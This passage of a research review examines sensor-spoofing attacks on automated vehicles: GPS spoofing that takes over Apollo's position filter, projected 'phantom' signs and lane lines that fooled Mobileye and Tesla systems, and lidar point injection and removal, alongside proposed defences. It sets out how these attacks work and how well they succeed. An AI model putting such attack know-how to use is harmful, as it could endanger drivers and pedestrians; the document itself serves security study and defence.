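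*P* is the variance of the predicted position, *R* is the variance of the GPS reading, and *K* is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to the prediction. Suppose the prediction is correct and an attacker shifts the GPS reading 0.5 metres to the right. If P = 0.09 and R = 0.01 (in square metres), then K = 0.9 and the estimate moves 0.45 metres. If the two variances are swapped, K = 0.1 and the same false reading moves the estimate only 0.05 metres.

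The filter also tests whether a reading is too far from the prediction to be believable. A common version computes

χ² = (z − x)²/(P + R)

and treats the reading as an outlier if the result exceeds 3.841. The false reading in the example gives 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 in both cases, so it passes. A shift of more than about 0.62 metres would fail. The attacker therefore has to start small, and in Baidu's Apollo, the driving system that Shen and colleagues studied, the filter receives five lidar readings for every GPS reading. A small false shift ought to disappear almost at once.

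### How GPS takes over the estimate

Shen and colleagues first measured how far an attacker could push Apollo's estimate under the best circumstances. They took a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, and searched for the most damaging sequence of false GPS positions for each ten-second stretch. In 76% of the stretches, fusion kept even that sequence from producing the 0.895 metres of sideways error needed to put a car off a local road.

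In 14% of the stretches, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The earlier example shows how it can happen. After the filter accepts a GPS reading, the variance of its estimate falls to (1 − K)P, which is 0.009 in both cases. Suppose the lidar locator then reports the true position with a variance of 0.01, and the small growth in variance between readings is ignored. If the false GPS reading moved the estimate by 0.05 metres, χ² for the lidar reading is 0.05²/0.019, or about 0.13. The filter accepts the lidar reading and removes nearly half the error. If the estimate moved by 0.45 metres, χ² is about 10.7, and the filter rejects the true reading as an outlier.

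The additional evidence from the lidar should expose the false position, but the filter discards it during a take-over. Shen and colleagues saw this in Apollo's logs, where lidar readings became outliers late in the affected stretches.

Take-overs were associated most strongly with high variance in the filter's estimate at the start and high variance in the lidar readings. Both come from sensor noise and imperfect map matching. In an artificial recording without noise, the largest error that spoofing could cause was 0.076 metres. Ordinary errors therefore create the opening for a deliberate attack, and a developer who tested spoofing only in a noise-free simulation would have concluded that the system was safe.

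### What FusionRipper achieved

An attacker outside the car cannot see the filter's variances, so FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, relies on the car's visible movement. The attacker follows the car and applies a small, constant false offset. If the car starts to drift within its lane, the filter is probably giving GPS more weight than usual, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. On the Sunnyvale recording, the full attack reached the off-road threshold in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 14.1% for the constant offset alone, 10.1% for the growing offset alone, and 3.7% for random false positions.

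The car moves in the opposite direction to the false offset. If its estimated position shifts to the right, the controller steers left to bring the estimate back to the centre of the lane. On Apollo's map the car appears to be driving correctly while its wheels are on the verge or across the centre line. A domain check that looked up the estimated position would return "inside" for a car that had left the road, which is a false acceptance. Shen and colleagues did not test a separate domain check, but Apollo's perception software only detects obstacles, and Apollo relies on the position estimate alone to locate the car relative to the road.

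The attack was tested on six recordings of real driving, four on local roads and two on highways. One was the Sunnyvale recording, and the other five came from a public dataset called KAIST Complex Urban. The local drives from that dataset were chosen because the filter's variance was lowest on them, which should make the attack hardest. If the attacker could keep going for two minutes, then on every recording the attack drove the car off the road at least 97% of the time and put it in the oncoming lane at least 91% of the time. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

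These rates use the best attack settings for each recording, which an attacker would not know beforehand. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings on four of the KAIST recordings and tried them on the fifth, the average success rates fell to 84.2% for off-road attacks and 80.7% for wrong-way attacks. These lower rates are a fairer estimate of what an attacker could achieve, provided the attacker can first practise on cars of the same model.

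The team simulated the attack by inserting false positions into real recordings. They transmitted no signals and put no car on a road. In most tests, they assumed that the car would move by the same amount as the error in its estimated position. They had no suitable map for the KAIST drives, so they replaced the lidar locator with an ideal one that always reported the true position, which should have made the attack harder. When they calculated the steering response on the Sunnyvale recording instead of assuming it, the rates were nearly unchanged, at 97.0% and 93.9%.

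Shen, Won and colleagues also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Their project page, *FusionRipper*, gives the simulated speed as 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. The demonstrations show that Apollo's other software did not prevent the crashes, but they provide little evidence about an attack at traffic speed.

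There is also little evidence beyond Apollo. FusionRipper succeeded in every attempt against two other publicly available filters, but random false positions also put the car off the road in over 95% of attempts against them. These filters' ordinary errors already exceeded a metre, so the attack's success against them proves little. According to the project page, the attack does not apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which uses cameras to keep to its lane, so the work does not settle the argument over the Regulus test.

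### What the car's motion adds

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the inertial readings and take-overs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Ghost Navigator* that this result missed the effect of the car's own motion. They built their own filter and fed it noise-free artificial data, so that any difference had to come from the motion. The Kalman gain for GPS position increased with acceleration. At a steady 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a fixed false offset moved the estimate about 15% further than expected, and the excess levelled off at around 16% at higher speeds. The rate of turning made little difference at constant speed.

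The speed reading that GPS supplies along with position seems to be part of the cause. When Zhang and colleagues removed that reading from the filter, the excess no longer varied with acceleration. The helicopter at White Sands had a similar hidden dependence on GPS, because its height estimate used GPS vertical speed.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues starts when the car is accelerating from a standstill or out of a turn, or when it is cruising on a straight road. An attacker can observe these phases from outside the car, unlike the filter's variances, and so does not need a first stage to look for a vulnerable moment. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with FusionRipper on recorded Apollo data, adding large errors to the false positions to make the test more realistic.

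| Measure | FusionRipper | The Ghost Navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road success rate | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Wrong-way success rate | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Mean time to leave the road | 20.2 s (standard deviation 12.3) | 16.6 s (3.6) |
| Mean time to reach the oncoming lane | 24.5 s (standard deviation 13.2) | 21.8 s (2.9) |

The new attack is only a few seconds faster on average, but its timing is much more predictable. The difference in success rates is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues had measured success rates of 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper with tripled errors, well above the rates in this comparison, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues also added delays for the attacker's reaction time. They also started the new attack within selected phases of the drive, but started FusionRipper at random points. They report rates of up to 100% elsewhere in the paper, but those come from repeating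 the attack at whichever starting point had worked best.

Unlike Shen and colleagues, they used a real vehicle, a small research platform running an educational version of Apollo. It drove at 1 to 4 metres per second on a closed road at their institute and struck the kerb both on a straight and in a turn after false positions entered its software. They give no success rate for these runs. For legal reasons they injected the false positions directly instead of broadcasting a signal, so the experiment did not test capturing a moving car's receiver. The platform could not exceed 4.5 metres per second, so the claim about high-speed cruising is supported only by simulation.

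The two teams tested public software releases on recordings, in simulators and on one slow research vehicle. They did not attack a commercial driverless service, but the results are relevant to Baidu's taxis in China, which use Apollo. Shen and colleagues say it is unclear whether services such as Waymo's are vulnerable, because companies do not publish their fusion software. Before publication, Shen's team warned 29 companies that were developing or testing automated vehicles. Synced (2021) reports that 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix.

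### Checking the position against the lane lines

Both papers discuss defences, but neither tests one. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging disagreements between GPS and lidar. They also suggest watching the filter's internal state for anomalies, but concede that this might miss a gradual attack. Shen and colleagues favour using a camera to compare the estimated position with the lane lines. Driver-assistance systems already detect lane lines, but Apollo at the time did not use them to check its position.

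In 2023, an overlapping team tested this idea. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, describe a defence called LD3, which measures the car's distance from the centre of its lane in two ways, once from the fused position and the map and once from the camera. If r<sub>i</sub> is the difference between them at reading *i*, the defence keeps a running score:

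S<sub>i</sub> = max(0, S<sub>i−1</sub> + |r<sub>i</sub>| − b)

The allowance *b* keeps ordinary disagreement from adding to the score, and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. With an illustrative allowance of 0.3 metres and a threshold of 1, a steady difference of 0.2 metres never adds to the score, while a difference of 0.5 metres triggers the alarm at the sixth reading. An attacker who keeps the difference below the allowance can avoid the alarm indefinitely, but the resulting error is too small to put the car off the road.

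The team added 562 FusionRipper attacks to four KAIST recordings of real driving. LD3 detected every attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms on normal driving. The camera readings during the attacks were calculated from ordinary footage, not filmed from a drifting car, but the team also tested LD3 on a full-sized research vehicle. The vehicle stopped in its lane with LD3, but without it the vehicle left the lane and the researchers had to stop it by hand. Zhang and colleagues did not test their later attack against LD3, but the attacker's timing should make little difference because LD3 detects the resulting drift.

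LD3 depends on visible lane lines, which were rarely missing in the recorded attacks. Only 15 of 1,813 starting points led to a successful attack on a stretch without them. An attacker could also falsify the lines, so after an alarm LD3 combines the camera and the fused position while the car brakes, rather than switching to the camera alone. It gives less weight to whichever has recently shown the larger departures from the centre of the lane.

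LD3 stops the car in its lane because a car with an unreliable position cannot safely find the hard shoulder. Shen, Luo and colleagues argue that this will usually avoid a collision if the vehicle behind is keeping a safe distance. But an attacker who only wants to block a motorway can do so by setting off the alarm.

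## Projected images taken for real objects

LD3 uses a camera to detect a false position, so it works only if the lane lines in the image are real. In 2019 and 2020, a group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel showed that commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) could react to pictures of signs, people and lane lines as they would to real ones. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call such a picture a phantom in *Phantom of the ADAS*. An attacker can project a phantom onto a road or a building, or hide it in an advertisement on a digital billboard.

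The group tested the Mobileye 630 PRO and the Tesla Model X, the latter with two generations of Tesla's onboard hardware (HW 2.5 and HW 3). The Mobileye is a windscreen camera with a small display, fitted to an existing car. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* explains that it is a Level 0 system, so it informs the driver but never steers or brakes. The Tesla's Autopilot feature steers and brakes under a driver's supervision.

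### False signs and the Mobileye

*MobilBye* (2019) first described the group's Mobileye tests. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, gave a fuller account. They drove a Renault Captur in a straight line at about 25 km/h while a projector showed a speed limit sign on a white screen. They changed one feature of the sign at a time.

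The device recognised every recoloured sign the researchers tried, even a black and white one, but it recognised none when they put the speed limit on seven wrong shapes, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. They made 20 drives for every hour of the day. False signs worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night, when there is less daylight to wash out the projection.

Another test used 21 speed limits that drivers would not normally see. The device displayed nothing for 15 of them. It showed 5 as 5, but it showed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the system does not ignore incorrect limits, but it ignored most of the ones they tried. The substitutions suggest that the software matches the image to the known sign it most resembles, without separately checking whether the sign makes sense.

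In the traffic demonstration, a drone carrying the projector cast a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit. The Mobileye displayed 90 km/h. In a later demonstration, a sign hidden in a billboard advertisement also produced a false notification.

### The Tesla's reactions

A false notification matters only if the driver acts on it, but the Tesla could act by itself. *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023) describes two of the team's Tesla demonstrations. A third appears in Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report.

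| False image | Setting | Reaction of the Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto the road | Closed road, cruise control at 18 mph (HW 2.5) | Braked to 14 mph |
| Stop sign shown for half a second in an advertisement | Television screen on a closed campus road (HW 3) | Stopped in the road |
| Lane lines projected onto the road | Autopilot engaged | Swerved to follow the lines until the driver braked |

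These were demonstrations, and the accounts give no success rates for them. In the pedestrian test, the car slowed by 4 mph, well short of an emergency stop. In the stop sign test, the screen stood in the middle of the road, whereas a real billboard would stand beside it. The test shows that Autopilot would obey a sign inside an advertisement, but it is weaker evidence of how well the attack would work from the roadside.

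The lane line test on the Tesla is easy to confuse with the drone test on the Mobileye. A person held the projector for the Tesla experiments because local law restricted drones near roads. A drone could presumably have been used instead, but the group did not show this. The newsletter item *phantom menace* also confuses the two products, reporting that the Tesla and the Renault responded by "swerving, stopping, or slowing". The Mobileye in the Renault can do none of these things, and Nassi and colleagues list projecting a false lane at it as future work.

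Ars Technica thought the Tesla mostly responded reasonably to deliberate attempts to confuse it, and that the swerve showed supervision working as intended, since the owner noticed the car going the wrong way and took over. That is a fair description of the test, but the owner knew something was about to happen. The article also mentions a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it safe to nap.

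Stickers on the road can also mislead a car about its lane, but someone has to put them there and they remain as evidence. A projection disappears when the projector is switched off, so the team considers phantoms more practical for an attacker than most earlier methods. Phantoms also require no knowledge of the car's software.

### Why the software accepted a picture

Developers train an object detector on many labelled images. If every pedestrian in those images is a real person, training does not penalise the detector for marking a picture of a person as a pedestrian. The detector learns outlines, edges and colours, all of which a good picture reproduces. The 2023 article describes a widely used detector that marks people printed on advertisements as pedestrians.

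A human driver would usually notice that the person on the asphalt is flat, or that a stop sign does not belong in a hamburger advertisement. A driver might also find it odd if a sign vanished as the car approached. The tested systems evidently did not use depth, context or persistence enough to reject the phantoms. On their project page, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues attribute the failure to what the models learned and say it is therefore not an ordinary bug that a programmer could patch.

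The Model X's reaction to a projected pedestrian is puzzling because the car had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, and neither radar nor ultrasound can detect a projection. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle seen by the camera even when no other sensor confirms it. This is a guess, since they could not inspect the software, but such a policy would be sensible. Radar can miss a real person, and braking for a picture usually does less harm than hitting someone. However, the policy would also let an attacker make the car brake by deceiving only one sensor.

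Extra sensors would help even less against a false stop sign shown on a billboard. Radar cannot detect what a sign shows, and a depth measurement would correctly match the flat panel in the camera image because the billboard is a solid object.

### Confirmation time and stopping distance

A system can filter out brief errors by waiting until an object has appeared in several consecutive images, since dirt and reflections often disappear within that time. An attacker therefore needs to know how long a phantom must last.

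The team measured this on the Tesla by projecting 24 videos of a stop sign onto a white screen two metres in front of the car. The projector showed 24 frames a second, and the videos displayed the sign for between one frame (about 41 ms) and 24 frames (one second) at a time. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than ten frames (416 ms). The longer the sign lasted, the fewer times it appeared in its video, from 24 times at one frame to once at 24 frames. If the team played each video once, the 100% recognition rate above 416 ms is based on 105 appearances.

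The Mobileye needed less time than the Tesla. The workshop paper found that 100 ms was enough for the Mobileye and that shorter projections failed. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, which draws on a talk the researchers gave in 2021, reports about 125 ms for the Mobileye and 400 ms for the Tesla. The project page says that a 125 ms sign on a billboard stopped the Tesla, but the 2023 article gives 500 ms for the billboard test. The 125 ms figure probably belongs to the Mobileye, although a sign that brief might have worked on the Tesla some of the time.

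At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres a second, so it travels about 2 metres in 125 ms and 6.7 metres in 400 ms. If *v* is the speed, *t* the confirmation time and *a* the deceleration, and other delays are ignored, the distance needed to stop is:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At an illustrative deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 19.8 metres while braking. Its total stopping distance is 21.9 metres with a confirmation time of 125 ms and 26.5 metres with 400 ms. If a real person steps out 21.9 metres ahead, the car with the 125 ms confirmation time stops just in time, but the car with 400 ms is still going at about 29 km/h when it reaches that point.

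Making a car wait longer before it reacts to an image defeats only the briefest phantoms. An attacker can leave the image up for two seconds, and a car can't safely wait that long before braking for a pedestrian, although the driver and bystanders are more likely to notice an image that stays. A car can usually wait half a second before acting on a new speed limit, so a designer could require the car to see a speed limit sign for longer than a pedestrian before responding. For a stop sign, the acceptable wait is somewhere in between, depending on how far away the camera first sees it.

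### Safe conditions and false objects

Like the lidar attack that hides a stopped car, these attacks can succeed while every listed condition of the operating domain holds. They exploit the false assumption, which probably appears in no list of conditions, that an object recognised by the camera is solid. Signs need a slightly different assumption, because a real sign is also a flat picture. A sign is genuine if a road authority put it there, and no measurement of its surface can fully establish that.

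Projected lane lines, like the false markings in the motorway example, can meet a written requirement for clear lines and still lead the car out of its lane.

A driverless car that stopped for a phantom sign would be driving normally and following traffic rules, not performing a fallback, so a monitor that checks for departures from the operating domain would not flag the stop. The danger depends largely on the traffic behind. If the stop is dangerous, the guarantee that the car is safe within its domain fails even though the car has not left it.

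Phantom signs could also cause a false acceptance if the domain check used them as evidence. Suppose a feature is designed only for roads with a limit of at least 80 km/h, and it infers the limit from signs. The 90 km/h sign projected over a 30 km/h street would then make the check return "inside" on a city street. The Mobileye has no such check, so the experiment shows only that the false reading is possible. A stored map with speed limits would expose the conflict if the car's position estimate was correct and the software did not simply override the map with the newer reading.

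A half-second image in an advertisement is hard to spot, so a Tesla driver may learn of the attack only when the car brakes. The driver can still override the car, but must first work out that there is no reason to stop.

### GhostBusters

The defence proposed by Nassi and colleagues, called GhostBusters, checks a sign after the ordinary detector has found it. It uses only the camera image, and gives four small neural networks different parts of the evidence:

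- The context model sees the surroundings with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface model sees the sign in colour, and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- The light model sees only the brightness, since a projected sign often emits more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth model sees how parts of the image shift as the car moves. Near objects shift more than distant ones, whereas everything on a flat wall shifts together.

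A fifth network combines what the other four extract and decides whether the sign is real. The team separated the cues because a single network tends to rely on whichever cue is easiest, probably brightness, and an attacker then needs to imitate only that cue. The four models disagreed in some way on 90% of the samples, which suggests they were not all using the same evidence.

The team trained GhostBusters on dashcam images of real signs on city streets at night and of phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, it detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. One network trained on the same task detected 97.6%, also with no false alarms. According to the 2023 article, phantoms fooled seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and 0.01% of the time with it. GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms in the main test, so the 0.01%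 figure probably comes from a stricter setting that also rejects some real signs.

A false alarm here means discarding a real stop sign, and a car passes a great many signs in a year, so even a low false-alarm rate could matter. The test produced no false alarms, but even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. The true bound is looser because the test set also contained phantoms. The team also chose the threshold to produce no false alarms, which makes the result more favourable.

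GhostBusters largely avoids the trade-off between confirmation time and stopping distance. It took about 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics card, although the depth model needs more than one image to measure movement. Kaspersky warned that such checks would turn cars into small clusters of supercomputers, which seems exaggerated for a system with about one million parameters.

The team tested the combination of models against an attacker with full knowledge of them, using eight standard methods for computing misleading changes to an image. The combination was more accurate than the individual models by over 50% on average. On a real road, the attacker also has less control than these methods assume, because sunlight and headlights alter the projection, and no choice of pixels can give a flat image the depth of a pedestrian.

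An attacker can choose where to project, and a smooth, flat surface near where a sign might stand would weaken both the surface and context cues. The team concedes that the depth cue is already weak for signs, because real signs are flat. The attacker can try to match the remaining cue, brightness. The team argues that defeating all the cues at once is difficult, and it may well be, but the tests described in the article do not include a physical attack designed to defeat GhostBusters. The umbrella experiments on drones are a reason for caution, because PercepGuard detected very few attacks once the attackers had designed their pattern to evade it.

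The reported figures also apply to projected signs at night. They do not measure how well GhostBusters would detect a sign on a bright digital billboard, and it was not trained to judge pedestrians or lane lines.

### Physical attacks on commercial sign recognition

The phantom tests used cars and devices that are now several years old. Other researchers have attacked commercial sign recognition with physical objects instead of light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used printed speed limit signs altered in ways meant to be hard for people to notice. The signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving, and the researchers did not have access to its software. The paper claimed this was the first successful physical attack of its kind on a commercial system.

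*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports a broader test of physical attacks from earlier research, this time on commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against particular functions, but they did not generalise, and overall they succeeded much less often than expected. An attack that works on a research model, or on one car, may therefore not work on another manufacturer's product.

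Phantoms would not necessarily fail as well, because they make a car recognise something false, whereas an attack that hides a sign makes it miss something real. The study found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, which affects the two kinds of attack very differently.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier, because the car needs to detect a sign only once to register it. If a car gets 20 independent looks at a sign and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the chance that the sticker works every time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the car instead has only a 10% chance of accepting a false sign on each look, the chance that it accepts the sign at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Successive camera images are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

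The memory is useful because a lorry can block a real sign a moment after the car has read it. But it does the opposite of a persistence check, which would treat a sign's sudden disappearance as a reason to doubt it. The study did not test projected images or billboard phantoms, so its results do not show whether the systems it tested would accept a stop sign shown for half a second. If one did, its memory could keep the false sign active long after the advertisement had changed.

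## Lidar made to see or miss objects

Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of infrared light. An attacker who sends it the same kind of light can create points where nothing stands or remove the points that belong to a real object. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road should not register as a real one, because the distances lidar measures there match flat asphalt.

### From pulse timing to points

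A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and waits for the echo. If *t* is the time between the two and *c* is the speed of light, the distance to whatever reflected the pulse is:

d = ct/2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. Distance and direction together give one point, and the lidar repeats the measurement in many directions to build its point cloud.

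A basic lidar cannot identify the source of a pulse. If it accepts a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the true echo, the point appears 15 metres beyond its true position. Many lidars keep only the strongest return in each direction by default, so a false pulse that is brighter than the true echo replaces it, adding a point in one place and removing one from another. An attacker may try to make the added points look like a car or a wall (object injection), or to remove so many points from a real object that the software no longer detects it (object removal).

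Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know about the lidar's timing. In a synchronised attack, the attacker predicts when the lidar will fire in each direction and times the false pulses to match. An unsynchronised attack sends light without that knowledge.

### From ten false points to six thousand

In 2015, researchers showed that recording a lidar's pulses and sending them back could create false objects. This relay attack does not require predicting when the lidar will fire, but it cannot place a false object closer than the attacker. Suppose the attacker stands 50 metres away and wants a false object at 10 metres. The false echo has to reach the lidar 67 nanoseconds after it fires, but the lidar's pulse takes 167 nanoseconds just to reach the attacker. To create the closer object, the attacker must predict when the real pulse will arrive and send the false one before then.

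From 2017 onwards, researchers used synchronised attacks, which rely on predicting the timing of the lidar's pulses. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, report that the number of false points these attacks could inject grew from 10 to 60 and then 200. The last figure comes from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), which reports at most 200 stable points on a Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar used in nearly all the early studies.

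Two hundred points are few for a nearby car, but detection software has to recognise real cars that produce few points because they are distant or half hidden behind another car. The 2020 attack copied such sparse patterns and placed them close to the vehicle. False points did not automatically produce a false object, however. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes that a team in 2019 found the detection software an obstacle to spoofing, though the team claimed a 75% success rate for its own attack.

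The early injection studies assumed that an attacker could produce any chosen pattern of points, but none had clearly demonstrated this. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues did so in a 2024 paper at the NDSS security conference, using an improved device to inject more than 6,000 points in the shapes of a car, a person and written text. With that many points, an attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detection software.

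They then tested nine lidars and could inject a chosen pattern only into the VLP-16. Much of the earlier research had therefore measured the weaknesses of a single product. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* quotes Sato making the broader claim that this kind of injection works only on first-generation lidars.

### Removal by points that are too close

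Removal attacks developed alongside injection attacks. An early version dazzled the lidar with a strong continuous beam, but it hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across and for less than four seconds.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, found a more effective method, which they call a Physical Removal Attack. Lidars and driving software discard points very close to the sensor, usually within a metre. The attacker sends bright, synchronised pulses that place false points inside this zone. The lidar keeps a false point instead of the pedestrian behind it because the false return is stronger, and the filter then deletes the false point for being too close. This leaves no points in the pedestrian's direction.

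Each step is reasonable by itself, since the strongest return normally comes from the real object and a point that close is normally useless, but the attack exploits the combination. It also takes effect before the detection software receives any data, so a better detector would still miss the pedestrian.

Cao and colleagues could remove points across a 45-degree arc. They tested three obstacle detectors, including the one in Apollo and the one in Autoware, another open-source driving system. In simulation, the attack led to collisions with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopping vehicle. Against a real vehicle moving at 5 km/h, it removed 90% of the target's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

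Two existing defences failed against the attack, so the team proposed two of their own. Fake Shadow Detection caught 91.2% of attacks and passed 82.5% of clean data. Azimuth-based Detection caught every attack and passed 99.98% of clean data. If these rates apply to each scan, and a lidar makes ten scans a second, Fake Shadow Detection would raise nearly two false alarms every second. Azimuth-based Detection would raise one about every eight minutes, which is still too often for a vehicle that stops at each alarm.

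### Timing randomisation and high-frequency removal

Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses. Manufacturers introduced this to keep lidars on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with one another, but it also defeats synchronised attacks. If the attacker's prediction of when a pulse will fire is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false point is 15 metres out of place. An attacker can no longer arrange false points into the shape of a car, or reliably place them in the narrow zone that the filter deletes.

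The team behind the first synchronised attack had proposed something similar years earlier. According to the 2020 survey, it suggested randomising the direction and waveform of the pulses, but conceded that none of its proposals was a complete defence.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that timing randomisation does not stop an attack called high-frequency removal, in which the attacker sends pulses far more often than the lidar does. Whenever the lidar is waiting for an echo, several false pulses arrive too, and the lidar usually records one of them because it is brighter. The measured distance is then essentially random, so the points of a real car scatter along the lidar's lines of sight and no longer form the shape of a car. The attacker cannot control where the points go, but removing an object does not require that control.

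The attack displaced more than 5,000 lidar points in an area ten metres square and hid five real cars. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the attack can affect almost all points within an 80-degree arc.

High-frequency removal lies between spoofing and jamming. The lidar still delivers a full set of readings that its software accepts as genuine, as in spoofing, but the readings carry almost no information, as in jamming. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) call it jamming in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*.

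### Pulse fingerprinting

Some newer lidars also try to recognise their own pulses. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but these lidars appear to send pulses in pairs, vary the interval within each pair, and accept an echo only if its interval matches. In the nine-lidar study, high-frequency removal had a success rate of only 2.1% against such a lidar.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper presented at NDSS in February 2025, explain why any false pulses got through. The lidar has to tolerate a small error in the interval. If the tolerance is *T*<sub>α</sub> and the attacker's pulses are *T*<sub>A</sub> apart, the chance that some pair of false pulses matches is ideally:

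min(1, T<sub>α</sub>/T<sub>A</sub>)

If the tolerance is a fifth of the gap between the attacker's pulses, for example, a false pair passes in one measurement in five. Once the gap is shorter than the tolerance, a false pair passes every time. Firing faster therefore defeats the fingerprint, but it also overheats the attacker's laser and makes it too weak to outshine the true echo.

The adaptive version of the attack avoids this by sending rapid pulses only while the lidar is scanning the direction of the object to be hidden. The attacker needs to know roughly where the lidar is in its scan, but does not have to predict individual pulses. In indoor tests on two Hesai lidars that use fingerprinting, the original attack never removed more than about 20% of the points in the target area. The adaptive attack removed all of them on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. The original attack worked on a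 third product, the Livox Mid-360, which had a weaker fingerprint.

Fingerprinting still limited the attacker. When the team widened the arc from 20 to 60 degrees, the XT32 lost only 38% of its points. A stricter fingerprint would help more, but sending extra pulses for authentication uses laser power, which manufacturers must limit to protect people's eyes.

### The moving-vehicle experiment

Before 2025, published tests of lidar spoofing had used vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h and ranges of no more than about 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that finds a lidar by its infrared light, keeps aiming at it as the vehicle approaches, and works from up to 110 metres away.

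Tests of the attack took place on a private road, with four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof. The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian who stood two metres to the side of the lane, with the attack device ten metres away. Measurement began when the car was 70 metres from the pedestrian and had reached its test speed.

The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The original attack was tested on a Livox Horizon with its manufacturer's detection software, and the adaptive attack on a Hesai AT128 with a detector from Apollo. The columns for driving without an attack show 100% minus the published detection rates.

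| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, under attack: missed | Horizon, no attack: missed | AT128, under attack: missed | AT128, no attack: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

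In the Horizon result, the software always detected the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack, but under attack it hardly ever did so until the car was within 20 metres.

The adaptive attack is harder to judge at close range, where its success rate fell to 50%. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and so did not fire. But between 20 and 30 metres, the Apollo detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, so the result there shows no effect. The evidence for the adaptive attack on a moving car comes from beyond 30 metres.

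A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so the measured blindness lasted 3.0 seconds as the car went from 70 metres to 20 metres from the pedestrian. If the attack also worked from 100 metres, the blindness would last 4.8 seconds, but the team did not measure the first 30 metres of the approach.

At an assumed ten scans a second, three seconds is 30 scans. The four runs together would have produced about 24 scans between 30 and 20 metres, so a 96% success rate there means about one detection across all four runs. An automated car might not have braked even for that detection if its software requires an object to appear in several scans in a row.

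The team chose 20 metres because the Queensland government gives that as the braking distance at 60 km/h, with no allowance for reaction time. A car that takes half a second to react has to detect the pedestrian about 28 metres away, and the attack still worked at that distance. If the pedestrian first reappears at 15 metres and the car brakes at once, it reaches the pedestrian at 30 km/h.

The team tested software-controlled driving at 5 and 15 km/h, but not at 60 km/h, using Autoware.ai on a small development vehicle with an older Velodyne lidar, the VLP-32c. At 5 km/h without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under a high-frequency removal attack, it drove into the dummy. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the team injected a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

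The high-speed test shows that the attack can hide a pedestrian long enough for a crash, and the low-speed test shows that Autoware drives into an object it cannot detect. The team argues from these two results that a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. That seems right for a car that detects obstacles by lidar alone, as the test vehicle did. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), removing an object from the lidar data can lead to a collision only if lidar dominates sensor fusion.

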